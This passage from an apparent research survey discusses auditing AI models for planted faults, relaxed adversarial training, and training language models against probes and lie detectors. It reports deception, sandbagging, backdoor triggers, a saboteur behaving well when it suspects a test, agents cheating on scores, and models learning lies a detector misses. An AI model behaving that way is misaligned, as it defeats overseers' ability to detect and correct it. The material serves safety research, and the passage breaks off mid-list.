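A reader of the post objected that the candidates aren't independent either, because their chances of being good all depend on how hard alignment is. If it is fairly easy, many training methods work, and if it is hard, almost none do. Suppose these cases are equally likely, with half of all candidates good in the easy case and none in the hard case. With the same 90% and 5% pass rates, a model that passes on the first attempt has about an 86% chance of being good. If four models fail and the fifth passes, the chance is about 45%. If nine fail and the tenth passes,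 it is only about 4%, because so many failures suggest that alignment is hard and that the inspector passed the tenth model by mistake.

Repairs complicate this further because the developers base them on the overseer's findings, so the next candidate isn't a random draw. Removing the cause of a fault makes the next candidate more likely to be good, but removing only the signs of it that the overseer noticed makes the candidate more likely to pass without being any better. One remedy is to keep some checks out of the repair process and use them only at the end. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that some measures of alignment are better held in reserve like this and others are better used in training.

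Anthropic acknowledges that repeating its routine selects for models that pass the audits, whether or not they are safe. It thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the proposed checks might repeat the routine thousands of times without weakening them much, but that a handful of repetitions could be enough to produce a dangerous model that passes if there are only two or three checks. It adds that any estimate depends on how likely misalignment was in the first place, which nobody knows.

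### Audits of models with planted faults

To measure how often bad models pass inspection, researchers need models with known faults, so they plant the faults themselves. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and others trained language models with backdoors, harmful behaviours that appear only after a trigger, and found that the deception persisted through safety training. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also credit that line of work with probes that detected when such models defected. A probe is a simple detector that reads a network's internal activity. This is encouraging for an overseer who can see the internals, although detecting a known kind of backdoor is easier than finding an unknown fault.

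Auditing games test the harder task of finding a fault without knowing what it is. One group plants the fault, and another looks for it. In a 2025 game, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this objective, then gave the model to four teams. Three teams found the objective. According to Anthropic, several independent methods could reveal important facts about the model. These methods included breaking its internal activity into interpretable features and getting it to write as someone other than the assistant.

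Auditors did less well against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team examined ten models. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary, testing behaviour alone was not enough to identify the sandbaggers. Some methods that used the models' internals looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after learning which models were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that this isn't strong evidence that the methods would have worked during the game. They also couldn't estimate a detection rate from a single team, and a team can't repeat a game once it knows the answer.

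AI agents can repeat a game as often as researchers like, since each run starts from the same state. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang et al., 2025) describes an agent that played the hidden-objective game and could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It won 13% of the time. Its main weakness was fixing on early ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and searching the training data mattered most for winning. The researchers had used the game while developing the agent, so it may win less often on a new model.

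Another of their agents held hundreds of probing conversations at once and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a human still had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

AuditBench is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country's interests, in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

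With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many opening passages, which the model under inspection then continued as plain text. Tools that read or altered the model's internals gave mixed results:

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | How they trained against confession | Effect of internals tools on average success |
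|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating answers that didn't confess | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Imitating answers that didn't confess | Little change |
| Documents | Also penalising confessions | Down 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | Also penalising confessions | Down 3.8 percentage points |

These tools sometimes helped a lot. In one group of models biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in one of 16 runs without them, in eight with a tool that lists the concepts active inside the network, and in 14 with a tool that describes the network's activity in plain language. However, two tools that used only the model's outputs reached 15.

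Good evidence didn't always lead to a correct diagnosis. One model cheated on programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers. Evidence from its internals pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The agent also sometimes followed false leads. One tool altered the network's activity to make the model more honest, but the altered model often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent's success rate with this tool fell to 22.3%.

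For intermittent oversight, these results suggest that access to a model's internals isn't enough unless the overseer can interpret the tools' output. A more capable overseer might do better than Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. The figures don't translate directly into the pass rates a developer needs. Naming a fault is harder than noticing that something is wrong, although having ten guesses makes naming it easier. Every model in the benchmark has a planted fault, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would reject a good model.

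In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned many copies of a model to have different behaviours, then trained one small add-on that makes each copy state what it has learned. They report the best results so far on an existing auditing benchmark, and the add-on also works on models fine-tuned in very different ways. An overseer could attach it to each new version of M. Like the other methods, it has so far been shown to work only on behaviours that someone deliberately trained into a model.

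### An audit before release

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and used two harmless versions for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts from around 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to tell the saboteurs from the harmless models.

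Bowman classified all five models correctly. He was over 97% confident about each saboteur and put the chance of sabotage below 50% for each harmless model. The agent's own report and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged individual acts of sabotage by the other two, but left these out when it summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other kinds of erratic behaviour. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

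This is fairly close to Hubinger's overseer, and here the human and the agent together did much better than the agent alone. The harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones, which made the saboteurs harder to tell apart from them. Treutlein and colleagues think the agent would have succeeded alone if it had compared the saboteurs with the released Sonnet 4.5.

On the other hand, the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide from an audit. In one transcript, an employee presses a saboteur to release another AI model without authorisation. The saboteur writes in its reasoning that the situation might be a test and that refusing could win it more autonomy for later sabotage, and then it refuses. This is the logic of deceptive alignment, and the auditor could see it only because the model wrote it down. The result is good evidence that such an audit catches models that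 sabotage openly, but much weaker evidence that it would catch a model that keeps its reasoning to itself or behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

### Automating the repair

If an inspection finds a fault, developers need a way to fix it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known faults, such as deception or flattering users. For each fault, five agents repeatedly proposed ways to retrain a small model, tested them and built on one another's results. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers rejected repairs that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities.

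The best repairs closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, depending on the fault, with 82% for deception. The top-scoring repair for each fault also improved results on a test that the agents hadn't optimised for. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others, which supports using varied checks to guide a repair.

In amplification, an older model would help repair a newer one that may be stronger. Chen and colleagues tried a version of this by having Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on a general measure of capability. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the same kind of audit guided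 the search and produced the final score, so some of the gain may come from selecting for high audit scores.

Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating by agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent exploited selection by repeated checking, resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three for its fault, and it was one of these resubmissions. A developer can guard against this kind of cheating by limiting how often anyone may submit the same model and by testing the winner again with fresh questions.

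Researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults. Chen and colleagues note that agents can't work on a fault that is too new or rare to have a test. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the repairs would survive extensive further training, which matters here because each repaired model would go back into the training loop.

### How closely planted faults resemble real ones

The faults in these experiments were planted by narrow, deliberate training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, readable part of a network, which may make the faults easier to find than ones that emerge gradually and spread through it. In their own experiments, success depended heavily on how the faults were planted. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, a larger difference than the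 best tool made. Nobody knows which type is closer to a model that becomes deceptive on its own.

Researchers can test an inspection by planting faults in a model. If they can build a dangerous model that passes, the developers know they have to improve the inspection. Anthropic considers a failure to build one only indirect evidence of safety, because the researchers can try only a few of the many ways a model could go wrong.

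Audits have also found behaviour that nobody planted. The cheating in Claude 3.7 is one example, and Bricken and colleagues' agent found odd behaviour in Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" state. In 2025 Anthropic said it had seen essentially no naturally misaligned model that would clearly have escaped thorough testing before release. This is somewhat reassuring about the models of that time, but such a record wouldn't include a fault that stayed hidden from every inspector.

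## Putting the inspector's verdict into the training loss

A model can change a great deal between inspections, and by the next one it may already have learned to hide its faults. In relaxed adversarial training, the overseer judges the model throughout training, and the verdict is added to the loss. Christiano proposed the basic idea, and Hubinger worked it out in detail in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), based on research he did at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance.

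The aim is a model that always behaves acceptably, which means it may be mistaken or useless but is never catastrophic. A poor estimate of what a transit system will cost is acceptable because it is an honest mistake, but an answer designed to trick the reader into running harmful code is unacceptable. Christiano wanted "acceptable" to be defined so that developers should be satisfied with a model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average, and so that requiring acceptable behaviour shouldn't make a hard training problem much harder.

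Marking unacceptable answers as wrong in the ordinary loss isn't enough, because a low loss guarantees nothing about questions unlike those in training.

### Failures that no test input can trigger

In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary (a person or another model) searches for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and the developers train the model on those inputs. If the adversary could find every such input, the final model would behave acceptably on all of them.

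Christiano's counterexample uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes from a public factoring challenge. Nobody had published its factors when Hubinger wrote about it. In the counterexample, a model behaves well unless its input contains those two factors. The model can easily recognise them by multiplying them and comparing the result with RSA-2048, but the adversary has to find them, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. Even an adversary that understood the model completely couldn't write an input that makes it misbehave, so adversarial training would never correct it. But someone will probably publish the factors one day, and the model could then come across them in use.

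The same trick works with any condition that is easier to recognise than to produce, cryptographic or not. A model trained on web text could use a particular year, such as 2030, as its trigger. An adversary can type a false date but can't write the real news of 2030, and a careful model might check for both. A model could also use a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. This is even harder for the adversary to supply than the factors of RSA-2048, which certainly exist, because nobody knows whether the hypothesis has a proof.

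### Describing a situation instead of producing it

Christiano's solution was to relax the adversary's task by letting it describe an input that would make the model fail instead of having to produce one. Such a description, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", is called a pseudo-input. The overseer then has to work out what the model would do on such an input, presumably by studying the model's internals.

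A pseudo-input α is a rule that is either true or false of each possible input x. If α is "contains the factors of RSA-2048", then α(x) is true for every text that contains the factors and false for all others. We can state this rule without having an example of a text that satisfies it.

Christiano wanted it to still be easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on all pseudo-inputs, and easy for the adversary to find one on which the model fails, if there are any. These conditions conflict because permitting a wider range of descriptions makes the adversary's job easier, but no model could pass on some descriptions. For example, any model fails by definition on "inputs that would make this model want to kill everyone", even if it will never receive one. Christiano's version therefore allows descriptions of the form "an input that contains X" and forbids ones that specify the failure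 itself.

Amp(M), the human with the model's help, does both jobs:

- As the adversary, Adv(M), it answers the question, "On which pseudo-input is M particularly likely to recommend an unacceptable action?"
- As the checker, C(M,α), it answers the question, "Is M unacceptable on pseudo-input α?", with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

The penalty is the checker's answer about the adversary's suggestion:

L_M = C(M, Adv(M))

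If the overseer concludes that M would misbehave on seeing the factors of RSA-2048, the penalty is 1, and training can start to remove the fault even though nobody has ever seen M misbehave this way.

An unaided person couldn't reliably act as the checker. In an earlier essay, *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano pointed out that a powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a human judge. He concluded that the judge should be a team of humans and AI that is more competent than the system in training. Amplification is one way to build such a team.

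Researchers later tried a different relaxation, called latent adversarial training, in which the adversary alters the network's internal activity. If one part of the network signals that the factors are present, the adversary could switch on that signal without knowing the factors. Nobody then has to reason about a hypothetical input. But the adversary might not find the signal if the network scrambles it and spreads it over many parts. The adversary might also cause bad behaviour in a harmless model that represents such behaviour only to predict it in others.

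### Weighing each situation by its probability

A penalty of 0 or 1 treats a failure that will happen every day in the same way as one that will almost certainly never happen. Hubinger replaced it with an estimate of risk. The number the developers care about is the probability that M behaves unacceptably on an input it meets in use:

P(C(M,x) | x∼deploy)

Here "x∼deploy" means that x comes from the range of inputs M will meet after its release, and C(M,x) means that M behaves unacceptably on x. Nobody can calculate this probability directly, so Hubinger has the overseer estimate it. He defines P_M(A | B) as the answer Amp(M) gives to the question, "What is the probability of A, given B?" The new penalty is:

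L_M = P_M(α(x) | x∼deploy) · P_M(C(M,x) | α(x), x∼deploy), with α = Adv(M)

The first factor is the chance that an input in use fits the adversary's description. The second is the chance that M behaves unacceptably if it does. Suppose the adversary is choosing between two situations:

| Situation | Chance that an input fits it | Chance that M then behaves unacceptably | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
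| An unusual request about server access | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| A routine coding question | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |

The adversary should report the request about server access, although coding questions come up 200 times as often.

The weighting also removes most of the need to forbid certain descriptions. If the adversary suggests "inputs that would make M want to kill everyone", the second factor is 1, but the first factor is close to zero for a safe model, so the penalty is too.

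These risks are for a single input, so they can look small even when the total risk is large. At 0.0005 per input, a model that answers 10,000 questions would give five unacceptable answers on average. Developers who think of deployment as a fixed set of inputs can instead consider the chance that the model behaves unacceptably on at least one of them, and Hubinger gives a version of the penalty for that case.

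The penalty can also understate the total risk because it counts only failures that fit the chosen description. If the two situations in the table don't overlap and M fails in no others, the total is 0.0007, not 0.0005. The adversary could cover the full 0.0007 by describing "either a request about server access or a routine coding question". An input fits that description with probability 0.201, and M then fails about 0.35% of the time, which gives 0.0007. One reader of Hubinger's post worked out that the penalty equals the full risk whenever the chosen description covers every failure.

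In the extreme case, the adversary could give "any input" as its description, and the overseer would have to estimate M's overall risk of failure without its help. Hubinger considered leaving the adversary out, but gave two reasons to keep it. First, a specific description directs the overseer to something it can check. Second, developers can train the adversary separately, by rewarding it for describing inputs on which the overseer thinks M is likely to fail.

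Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) studies how to estimate the probability that a model behaves catastrophically on a given range of inputs. Its example is an engineering assistant with a separate detector for catastrophic outputs. The developers have the resources to use the detector in training but not to run it on everything the assistant writes afterwards, so they need to estimate how often the detector would have flagged an output.

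Some of the probabilities the overseer is asked for concern mathematical facts, such as whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis exists. Standard probability theory has no room for uncertainty about such facts, so Hubinger instead asks the overseer to price a bet. A contract pays $1 if A and B are both true, and the buyer gets a full refund if B is false. The overseer names the price at which they would expect to break even, which they can do without settling the mathematical question. Because the buyer keeps the contract only if B is true, the fair price is the probability of A given B. A price of 20 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.2.

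Another difficulty is that the inputs M receives in use depend partly on what kind of model training produces. A reader worried that this could make the adversary's reasoning circular. If the adversary reports a dangerous situation, we can expect training to remove the danger, so the situation no longer seems worth reporting. But if the adversary doesn't report it, training won't remove the danger. The reader suggested asking what would happen if the developers stopped training and released M now. This avoids the circularity, but the overseer then has to reason about a release that isn't going to happen.

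### Adding the estimate to the imitation loss

In the 2020 survey, Hubinger trains M jointly to imitate Amp(M) and to lower the overseer's estimate of catastrophe. A simple way to write this is:

total loss = imitation loss + λ · L_M

The number λ (lambda) sets how much the estimated risk counts in the total loss. The survey doesn't give a value for it. Suppose a change to M would lower the imitation loss by 0.01 and raise the estimated risk by 0.002. If λ is 1, the total loss falls by 0.008, so training favours the change. If λ is 10, the total loss rises by 0.01, so training works against it. A very large λ would push M towards saying as little as possible, because a model that refuses every question is also acceptable.

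Christiano's binary penalty gives gradient descent little signal, since a change that halves the risk may leave the verdict at "unacceptable". An estimated probability would fall by half, so the loss would reflect the improvement.

But a training run can involve a huge number of steps, and a person can't give a new estimate after each one, so developers would probably have to train a network to predict the overseer's estimates. They would then use those predictions in the loss. M could lower its loss by exploiting mistakes in the predictions, even if the overseer would never have made those mistakes.

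Another problem is that M appears in L_M twice, as the model under inspection and as part of Amp(M). If training could adjust both, it could lower the penalty by making the inspector worse at detecting problems. The developers therefore need to freeze the copy of the model inside the overseer and adjust only the model being inspected. The target model is the natural choice for the frozen copy because it is already fixed for the length of a round.

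### What a clean test record shows

This is much more complicated than testing M many times. Hubinger calculated how much assurance testing can give in a favourable case. Suppose M behaves acceptably with the same unknown probability *p* at every step, independently of the other steps. Before the tests, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 seems equally likely (a uniform prior). M then behaves acceptably in all *n* test steps, and the developers want to use it for *m* more.

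Averaged over all values of *p*, the chance of *n* acceptable steps in a row is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + m in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a model with a clean test record also stays clean in use, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

m/(m + n + 1)

After a million clean test steps, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.1% over the next 1,000 steps of use, 50% over the next million, and 99.9% over the next billion. These figures are somewhat pessimistic, since the uniform prior gives a lot of weight to models that fail often. They still show that this kind of testing is reassuring only when there is far more testing than use, and a widely used system could easily answer more questions in a day than it was tested on.

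The picture improves if a single failure isn't a disaster. The chance of two or more failures is:

m(m − 1)/((m + n)(m + n + 1))

With a million test steps and 1,000 steps of use, this chance is about one in a million. If disaster requires two failures in a row, the chance is about two in a billion. So it may be worth a lot of effort to make sure people can recover from one bad answer. Continuing to train the model during use doesn't achieve this by itself, because some mistakes would do permanent damage before they could be corrected, though it might increase the number of mistakes needed to cause such damage.

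The calculation holds up fairly well against a deceptive model that can't tell testing from use. Suppose M's goal is to pass testing without misbehaving and then misbehave at least once in use. If it can't distinguish between inputs, its best strategy is to misbehave at random at a low rate. For n = 1,000,000 test steps and m = 1,000 steps of use, the best rate is about one in a million. Testing would catch such a model about 63% of the time. If the model got through, its chance of misbehaving in use would be m/(m + n), again about 0.1%.

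A deceptive model that can tell testing from use breaks the assumption that all steps are alike. If M misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a million test steps without them give no information about the step on which they appear. The formula still gives 0.1%, but that number is now meaningless. The estimate can also fail when the inputs in testing and use come from the same source, because M might misbehave only on the rare inputs where it would do the most harm.

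Hubinger suggested restoring the assumption by using M only on inputs that M would classify as typical of training. Another option is to train M until it no longer represents any difference between training and use. Either option would require developers to read how M represents its situation, so they'd need the same transparency tools as an overseer. Restricting M to familiar questions would also make it less useful.

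### What the overseer has to be able to do

Hubinger lists four conditions for relaxed adversarial training to cover the failures that testing misses. In each, ε (epsilon) is the highest risk the developers will accept.

1. If the overseer estimates that the risk is below ε, it really is below ε.
2. For every model with a risk above ε, there is some pseudo-input that would convince the overseer of this.
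3. The adversary can find such a pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
4. Training can find, without too much difficulty, a model that the overseer is confident has a risk below ε.

To make accurate estimates, the overseer must know what counts as unacceptable, how likely each situation is and what M would do in it. Hubinger assumes that the line between acceptable and unacceptable actions is clear enough for a model to learn. A reader doubted that people could judge behaviour in future worlds they can't understand, even with powerful help. They suggested that acceptable behaviour might have to include responding properly to people's feedback as events happen, which would leave less to decide in advance.

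The overseer can be quite unsure how likely most situations are, as long as it can still lower its estimate of the overall risk for a good model. Predicting what M would do is harder, because the overseer can't run M on the factors of RSA-2048. Hubinger answers that a condition can affect M's behaviour only if M can detect it. If M responds to the factors, something inside M must check for them. Amp(M) has M's help and more time to think, so it should know about every condition M knows about.

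Finding a bad situation usually seems harder than recognising one, which would give M an advantage over the adversary. But a model that plans to misbehave in a certain situation has already thought of that situation, so the adversary only has to find the plan in M's internals. This argument fails if the model behaves well only until it thinks the matter through, because there is no plan yet to find. The penalty itself doesn't solve this problem.

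The overseer can begin by assuming that any model it doesn't understand might be dangerous, and lower its estimate of the danger only as it comes to understand the model. To get a low penalty, a deceptive model then has to give the overseer false evidence that it is safe, because being unreadable keeps the penalty high. The adversary's task is easier too, because for the parts of M that nobody can read, it can suggest any failure that the readable parts don't rule out.

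However, this suspicion makes it harder for a good model to pass. Suppose the overseer assigns a 1% risk to any model it can't read, and the developers will accept a risk of one in a million. A good model must then be transparent enough for the overseer to lower its estimate by a factor of 10,000. If the model's workings remain obscure, the overseer will assign it the same 1% risk as a bad model it can't read. An overseer could satisfy the first three conditions by never becoming confident in any model, but then no model would pass.

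Hubinger therefore considers the fourth condition the most critical. A safe model has to exist, perform well enough to be worth using, and be transparent enough for the overseer to see that it is safe. If no method can make a competitive model this transparent, he thinks relaxed adversarial training, at least in the form he describes, has little chance of working. He offers reasons to hope that the other conditions hold, but for this one he can mostly just say that transparency tools would need to let the overseer know more about M's internal structure than M does.

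Two of his other hard cases show how much the overseer would have to understand:

- M may carry out a learning process of its own and produce new behaviour that wasn't there during the inspection. Even if M has a harmless objective, what it learns this way might not be harmless, so the overseer has to check how M learns as well as what M currently does.
- M may contain its own model of what the overseer would call unacceptable. A well-meaning model could use this to avoid unacceptable actions. A deceptive one could use it to pick the unacceptable actions that the overseer won't recognise. The overseer may be able to tell these apart if it can look back at how that part of M developed.

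### A model that helps to judge itself

The adversary, the checker and the probability estimates all come from Amp(M), so M helps assess itself. Suppose M is already deceptive. When the person asks which situation is most dangerous, M could suggest a badly spelled question and then truthfully report that it would answer that question well. The penalty would be close to zero, and the person might not notice anything wrong.

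If M is behaving unacceptably, Amp(M) might do the same. Hubinger calls preventing this the recursion problem, and he separates it from the oversight problem, which is how a trustworthy Amp(M) can correct a faulty model. The four conditions above are about oversight, and they are of little use if the overseer itself has been compromised.

He gives several reasons why the recursion problem may be solvable. People take part in Amp(M), at least early on, which should keep it better behaved and more capable than M alone. The procedure also doesn't have to work for every possible model. It can fail badly on a thoroughly deceptive M, provided that training never produces one. The argument resembles a proof by induction, so it needs every step to hold. The developers start with a model too weak to deceive anyone, and then show that a trustworthy overseer always keeps the next model trustworthy too.

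Using an older, trusted version of M inside the overseer helps here, as it does in intermittent oversight. Including the verdict in the loss should also make M drift less between trusted versions, so each one may stay useful for longer.

Another option is to build the adversary as a system separate from M. The developers would then have to make sure the adversary was safe, which could be just as hard. Hubinger suggests giving it such a narrow job that it couldn't learn to deceive anyone. For example, it might only prove theorems of the form "if α holds, there is an input on which M is unacceptable". The assumption α could be something the adversary can't prove, and its reward would depend on how probable the overseer considers α. But proving anything like this about M would require a precise mathematical definition of "unacceptable", which the developers don't have.

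### Preventing deception or hiding it

The main argument for putting the verdict in the loss is that the penalty can act before M becomes deceptive. Hubinger hopes it will provide a consistent gradient away from deception throughout training. If a small change took M slightly closer to deception, the overseer's estimate would rise slightly, and the next training steps would undo the change. M would therefore never become a skilled deceiver that the overseer had to outwit.

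For this to work, the estimate has to respond to early signs of deception. An overseer that recognises only fully formed deception would give the same low estimate at every earlier step, so training would have nothing to correct. This is one reason Hubinger wants the overseer to enforce a simpler condition that rules out deception, such as myopia. A gradual loss of myopia might be visible before M has any plan to deceive.

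The main objection is that training lowers the overseer's estimate of the risk, but not necessarily the risk itself. Suppose the overseer has a tool that detects long-range planning in one part of the network. Training can lower the penalty by removing the planning or by moving it to a part the tool doesn't cover. Suppose either change would reduce the weighted penalty by 0.5. Removing the planning raises the imitation loss by 0.2, because M gets worse at predicting people who plan ahead, while moving it raises the imitation loss by only 0.05. The total loss falls by 0.3 in the first case and by 0.45 in the second, so training favours moving the planning to where the tool can't detect it, even if nothing in M aims to deceive anyone.

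A reader of Hubinger's 2019 post stated the objection in general terms. If a training process would otherwise produce an unaligned model, adding the overseer's verdict to the loss may make the model acceptable. If it doesn't, the developers have trained the model to look acceptable, which makes its bad behaviour harder to find and amounts to training it to be deceptive.

Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but thought it was manageable. The verdict has to be reliable only until the model becomes deceptive, which never happens if the method works. So the developers have to deal with overfitting rather than with a model that is actively trying to trick them. Gradient descent could overfit to the verdict by producing a model that satisfies the overseer without meeting the condition the overseer is checking. He considered this problem solvable, and hoped that a condition as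 easy to verify as myopia would leave little room for it.

This reply has some merit. An active deceiver can study its overseer, plan around future inspections and hold back until it is safe to act, while gradient descent only follows small improvements in the loss. Developers also have experience with ordinary overfitting and can look for it by testing on cases they kept out of training. But gradient descent has the advantage of getting feedback from the overseer at every step, whereas a deceptive model under intermittent oversight might have to guess what the overseer will check next.

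*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes a related distinction about using a helper model to supervise a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit the helper when training optimises the helper's output than when the main system pursues a goal largely independent of that output, for instance when the helper is an interpretability tool that checks for unwanted optimisation. By this reasoning, moving the same tool from a periodic check into the loss makes it less reliable. The danger also grows as the main system becomes more capable, because it has more resources for finding weaknesses.

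One of the two problems Hubinger separates can also lead to the other. If training first makes M's planning undetectable to the overseer, deception could later develop in that planning without raising the penalty. M would then be actively deceiving the overseer, and the penalty would reward it for hiding the deception better. Hubinger's reply therefore depends on the overfitting staying small from the start of training.

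An overseer that distrusts what it can't read offers some protection, since hiding the planning should make M harder to read and so raise the overseer's estimate. Training would then have to make M look transparent while it was hiding something, which ought to be harder than making it obscure. How much harder depends on whether the tools can tell a full explanation of M from a partial one that looks complete. Developers can't tell from a low penalty whether training has removed the fault or only the overseer's ability to see it, so they would need evidence from a check that training had never used.

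## What happens when models are trained against a detector

Hubinger and one of his readers disagreed about whether training on an overseer's verdict would remove a fault or only hide it. Experiments can partly settle the question. Since 2019, researchers have trained language models against detectors, mostly probes, that are much simpler than an assisted human, and then checked whether the models had improved or had only stopped setting off the detector.

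If a separate measure of behaviour improves along with the detector's score, training has probably removed at least part of the fault. If only the detector's score improves, the model has evaded the detector.

### How well a probe lasts without any pressure

Any further training changes a network, so a probe might stop working even if nobody trained against it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) provides a baseline by fitting probes for harmful requests on base models from four families and testing them on two kinds of successor, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's outputs. The direction in the network's activity that marks a harmful request had turned by up to 35 degrees, but the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before.

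The probes also flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful in an independent set, and a threshold chosen on one dataset didn't suit another. A developer who added such a probe to the training loss would penalise many harmless conversations.

### Lie detectors that help to label training data

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model while a monitor checked its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and penalised any stated plan to cheat on the task. The written reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor, as Cundy and Gleave (2025) recount in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*.

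Cundy and Gleave of FAR.AI studied when training with a lie detector leads to honesty and when it leads to evasion. They imagined a developer with two kinds of labeller. The cheap ones don't notice lies and tend to prefer them to the truth, while the expensive ones recognise every lie. The developer pays expensive labellers to check 5% of the data and trains a lie detector on the results. The detector then screens the rest and sends suspicious answers to an expensive labeller.

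The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, a chief financial officer asks an AI system that runs a phone app whether anything unusual has happened. The system has a record of the app recommending unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive answer is that nothing unusual has happened. The lie detector was a probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and the researchers trained the same model on the resulting labels.

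On their scale, a truthful answer is worth 1 point, a lie that the detector misses is worth 2, and a lie that it catches is worth −1. If the detector catches a fraction *t* of all lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector can expect this many points per lie:

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is more than 1 only if *t* is below one third, so indiscriminate lying isn't worthwhile even against a mediocre detector. But a model that learns which lies the detector misses can get 2 points every time, even if there are few such lies.

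The results depended heavily on the detector and on the training method:

| Training method | Share of lies the detector catches | Share of the trained model's answers that are lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In DPO, the model learns only from the fixed pairs of answers in the dataset, without this trial and error.

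Under GRPO, the share of lies jumped to over 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of them. The model in the second row can't have been lying indiscriminately, since that would have earned it only 0.29 points per lie. Almost all its answers scored below the detector's threshold. Under DPO, the share of lies rose gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the DPO model learned how often the labels favoured lies but couldn't learn which lies would evade the detector, because its training didn't include scores for its own answers.

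The developer's choice of threshold can therefore matter a great deal. When Cundy and Gleave allowed about one false alarm per 100 truthful answers, the detector caught about 91% of lies. When they allowed only one per 1,000, it caught about 68%. A developer trying to save money on reviews would be tempted to choose the stricter limit, and could end up with a mostly deceptive model.

Limiting how far the model could drift also helped. GRPO normally includes a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far a model's predictions have moved from those of a reference model. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception down towards zero. With a weak penalty, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and the text became repetitive. The penalty made much less difference when the detector caught about 90% of lies. Because the penalty keeps the model close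 to the reference model, it promotes honesty only if the reference model is already fairly honest, as Llama was.

Even the results in which models became honest are somewhat fragile. In every version of the experiment, telling lies that the detector misses is still the highest-scoring strategy, and the models became honest because training didn't find it. When Cundy and Gleave used a more powerful reward model with GRPO, training generally produced more deception at the same detection rate. They expect larger models to learn from fewer examples of successful lies. But probes tend to become more accurate as models grow, and the three sizes of Llama they tried showed no clear trend.

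The experiment is harsher than Hubinger's proposal in one respect, because its cheap labellers reward lying directly. The imitation loss rewards M for matching the assisted human, so it doesn't reward lying unless that person's answers are deceptive. The incentive to evade the overseer would come from faults that happen to make imitation easier, and it might be weaker than in the experiment.

### A reward read from a frozen copy

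Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes as the main source of reward and found no sign of evasion. They work at Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability. The fault they wanted to remove was hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact, and the model was Google's Gemma 3 12B. Their method has four steps:

1. One probe picks out the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
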